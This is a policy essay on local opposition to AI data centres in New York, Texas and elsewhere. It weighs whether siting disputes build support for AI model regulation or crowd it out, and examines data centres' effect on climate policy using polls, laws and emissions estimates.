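Three weeks earlier, on 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause will last up to a year while officials write standards. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which criticises the pause, says developers may have to pay for new clean power and contribute to local projects such as childcare. It calls the fears about water and energy "disproven", but cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

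Hochul had less to lose than Abbott, because the largest data centres had mostly gone to other states. A single local project can decide whether a moratorium becomes law. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow* (2026).

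### The case that data centres recruit people

Supporters of spillover argue that visible local costs, such as higher electricity bills, bring in people who aren't moved by warnings about distant risks like superintelligence, and that these people then learn who owns the AI industry and how lightly regulated it is. In Texas, Democrats and Republicans fought the same projects. Politicians noticed, and the governor, who had courted the industry, ordered a pause three months before the 2026 election. He lost, but his defeat doesn't prove that data centres decide elections, since Texans were also voting on many other issues.

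Many opponents of data centres must also worry about AI itself. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed new data centres and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. At least four in ten must therefore hold both views. A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

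But opponents of data centres don't necessarily object because of those worries. In September the *New York Times* and Siena University polled 1,503 likely voters, 61% of whom opposed building data centres for AI. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 32% named water or the environment as their main concern and 21% named effects on local communities. Another 18% distrusted or disliked AI, and 10% were concerned about its regulation. More than a quarter therefore gave a reason to do with AI itself and might be recruited to campaign for AI regulation, though data centres weren't a priority for most of these voters.

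### What the five-country study shows

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, makes the fullest argument for starting with everyday concerns. It combines a test of campaign messages with a separate June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

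The researchers also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million people across the five countries, are the most relevant group for data centres. They worry about climate change more than average and expect AI to make it worse. They vote and sign petitions often, and 60% think AI is regulated too little. This group shows that the two causes can share supporters, as affect generalisation would predict.

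In October 2025, 1,063 people, all in the United States, took part in the message test. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

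This is good evidence about which of these messages Americans prefer, but weaker evidence about mobilisation, because the method only compares messages with one another. One of the 18 would still come first even if none of them would get anyone to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can also pull down the result for the whole theme, as happened with mental health. None of the messages mentioned electricity, water or the climate, so the test provides no direct evidence about data centres.

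The argument that everyday concerns can lead to protection against catastrophe is advocacy. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and the others for a campaign agency and a think tank, and they were looking for ways to mobilise the public. They suggest that anger over teenagers who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots could lead to testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help protect against larger dangers. They cite the environment as a precedent, because separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting policy agenda. They have no data on whether concerns about AI will merge in the same way, and they acknowledge that spillover is "not guaranteed" and that campaigns could win parental controls and go no further.

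Their argument works less well for data centres than for chatbots, because checking a cooling system doesn't involve examining an AI model. An inspector who tests whether a chatbot encourages suicide is already examining a model, and could also test whether the same model gives help with weapons.

### The case that siting rules use up the demand for action

Environmental conditions on data centres could satisfy many opponents without making AI safer. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026) found that voters supported data centres powered by clean energy by a margin of 25 points. The Rainey Center found that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle their water. Both groups have policies to promote and chose the wording of their polls, so the real effects may be smaller. But if the polls are even roughly right, a developer could win over a hostile town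 with solar panels and better cooling without changing the model it trains.

The Texas audit shows how narrow such demands can be. In his letter, Abbott (2026) asked each project about subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership. He did not ask what the computers would run, how the owner would test a model or who would pay if it caused harm. A politician in his position can claim to have stood up to the AI industry without regulating its models.

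But a narrow audit like this crowds out other rules only if legislators would otherwise have done more about AI models. Most of the disputes are handled by utility commissions and environmental agencies, which wouldn't otherwise be testing models. If the disputes compete with AI regulation at all, it is probably for legislators' time and campaigners' energy.

### Where the two demands met

New York's leaders acted on both AI and data centres, but in separate measures. A few months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the most advanced models, the legislature passed its own data centre moratorium. Hochul's office thought that bill needed more work, so she issued her order instead. In Texas, Abbott signed two laws in June 2025. Senate Bill 6 sets conditions for connecting large electricity users to the grid, and the other law bans a few deliberate misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to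 harm themselves. The AI law requires little of developers of the most advanced models, but it passed in the same session as the electricity law, so the legislature evidently had time for both.

Senator Bernie Sanders joined the demands in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to let democracy catch up with AI and its effects on workers. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop construction until Congress had passed safeguards on AI. This makes construction a bargaining tool that both environmental and safety campaigners can use. The bill has not become law, and it goes much further than most opponents of data centres want, since only 38% of the likely voters in the September poll supported a complete ban on new construction.

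President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws treated data centres separately from AI models, which fits the crowding-out argument better. It called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but with several exemptions, including one for most state rules on data centres. Under such a law, a state could deny a data centre water but might not be able to require tests of the AI models it runs. Crowding out is a less likely cause of this split than the industry's and the White House's opposition to rules on models, which predates the protests of 2026. Still, the order shows that officials can accept state rules on data centres while opposing rules on models.

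On this evidence, data centre disputes haven't displaced laws on AI models, and they haven't yet produced any either. They may have helped by prompting the collection of information that regulators could use, though few of the protesters intended this. An ERCOT audit asked for each project's owners and peak electricity use, and by early November it had received answers about 93% of 465 projects. A government that wanted to limit the training of the most powerful models would need a list like this, because it would have to know who controls the largest concentrations of computers. ERCOT's list isn't enough, since it doesn't separate AI from other computing.

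A local ban may also move a data centre rather than stop it. Dan Diorio of the industry's Data Center Coalition said that New York's moratorium would send investment elsewhere. In the Rainey Center's poll, 48% of voters wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if companies built more data centres abroad, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. Moving a data centre abroad solves the problem for its neighbours, but it could make AI governance harder if the new host country applies less scrutiny.

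### When AI weakens climate policy

AI can also set back climate policy. In July 2025, Georgia's utility regulators let the state's main power company keep running coal units it had planned to close by 2028. The company expected demand to rise steeply, mostly because of data centres. Three months earlier, President Trump had signed an order to support coal mining and coal power, giving the electricity needs of AI data centres as one reason.

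Georgia is better evidence than Trump's support for coal, because the Georgia company changed its plans as its forecasts rose. Trump supported coal in his first term, years before ChatGPT, so AI probably gave him another argument for something he already wanted to do. However, the Texas queue shows how unreliable such forecasts can be. If many of the expected data centres never arrive, the coal units will have stayed open to meet demand that didn't materialise.

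New York is a poor example of data centres weakening climate policy. Hochul approved a delay to the state's emissions targets in May 2026, two months before she paused data centres, but she cited energy costs for consumers, not AI, and New York had few of the largest data centres that could have raised those costs. The link could become stronger if data centres push up bills, because voters who pay more for electricity tend to be less willing to accept climate policies that might add to the cost.

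Restrictions on data centres can even increase emissions. The Texas pause applied to grid connections, so companies could avoid it by installing gas turbines on their own sites. Grid power in Texas includes a lot of wind and solar, so a company that generates its own power from gas may emit more than it would have without the pause.

Technology companies reply that AI will cut more emissions elsewhere than it causes. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold it back. Google's emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, which the company attributed mainly to data centres and its supply chain.

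The International Energy Agency's 2025 estimates give this reply some support. The agency estimated that electricity for data centres, for all computing and not only AI, causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. It expected 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. If industries widely adopted existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and buildings more efficiently, they could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, around 5% of emissions from energy. In a 2025 study, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated larger savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from the use of AI in electricity, food and transport.

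Data centres' emissions are more certain than the savings from AI. A data centre that runs on gas emits carbon dioxide as soon as it opens, whereas the savings depend on thousands of companies choosing to use AI for efficiency. The agency itself saw no momentum towards adoption on that scale. AI can also help oil companies find and extract more oil, and people may drive more or use more heating if these become cheaper.

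Even if the savings are fully realised, they don't justify keeping a coal plant open. Software that balances a power grid works equally well on wind-powered computers, and much of it is far smaller than the models that need the largest new data centres. A government could therefore require clean electricity for data centres and still get the savings. This would cost developers more and might delay some projects, but about two thirds of Americans in the AP poll, including a majority of Republicans, supported such a requirement.
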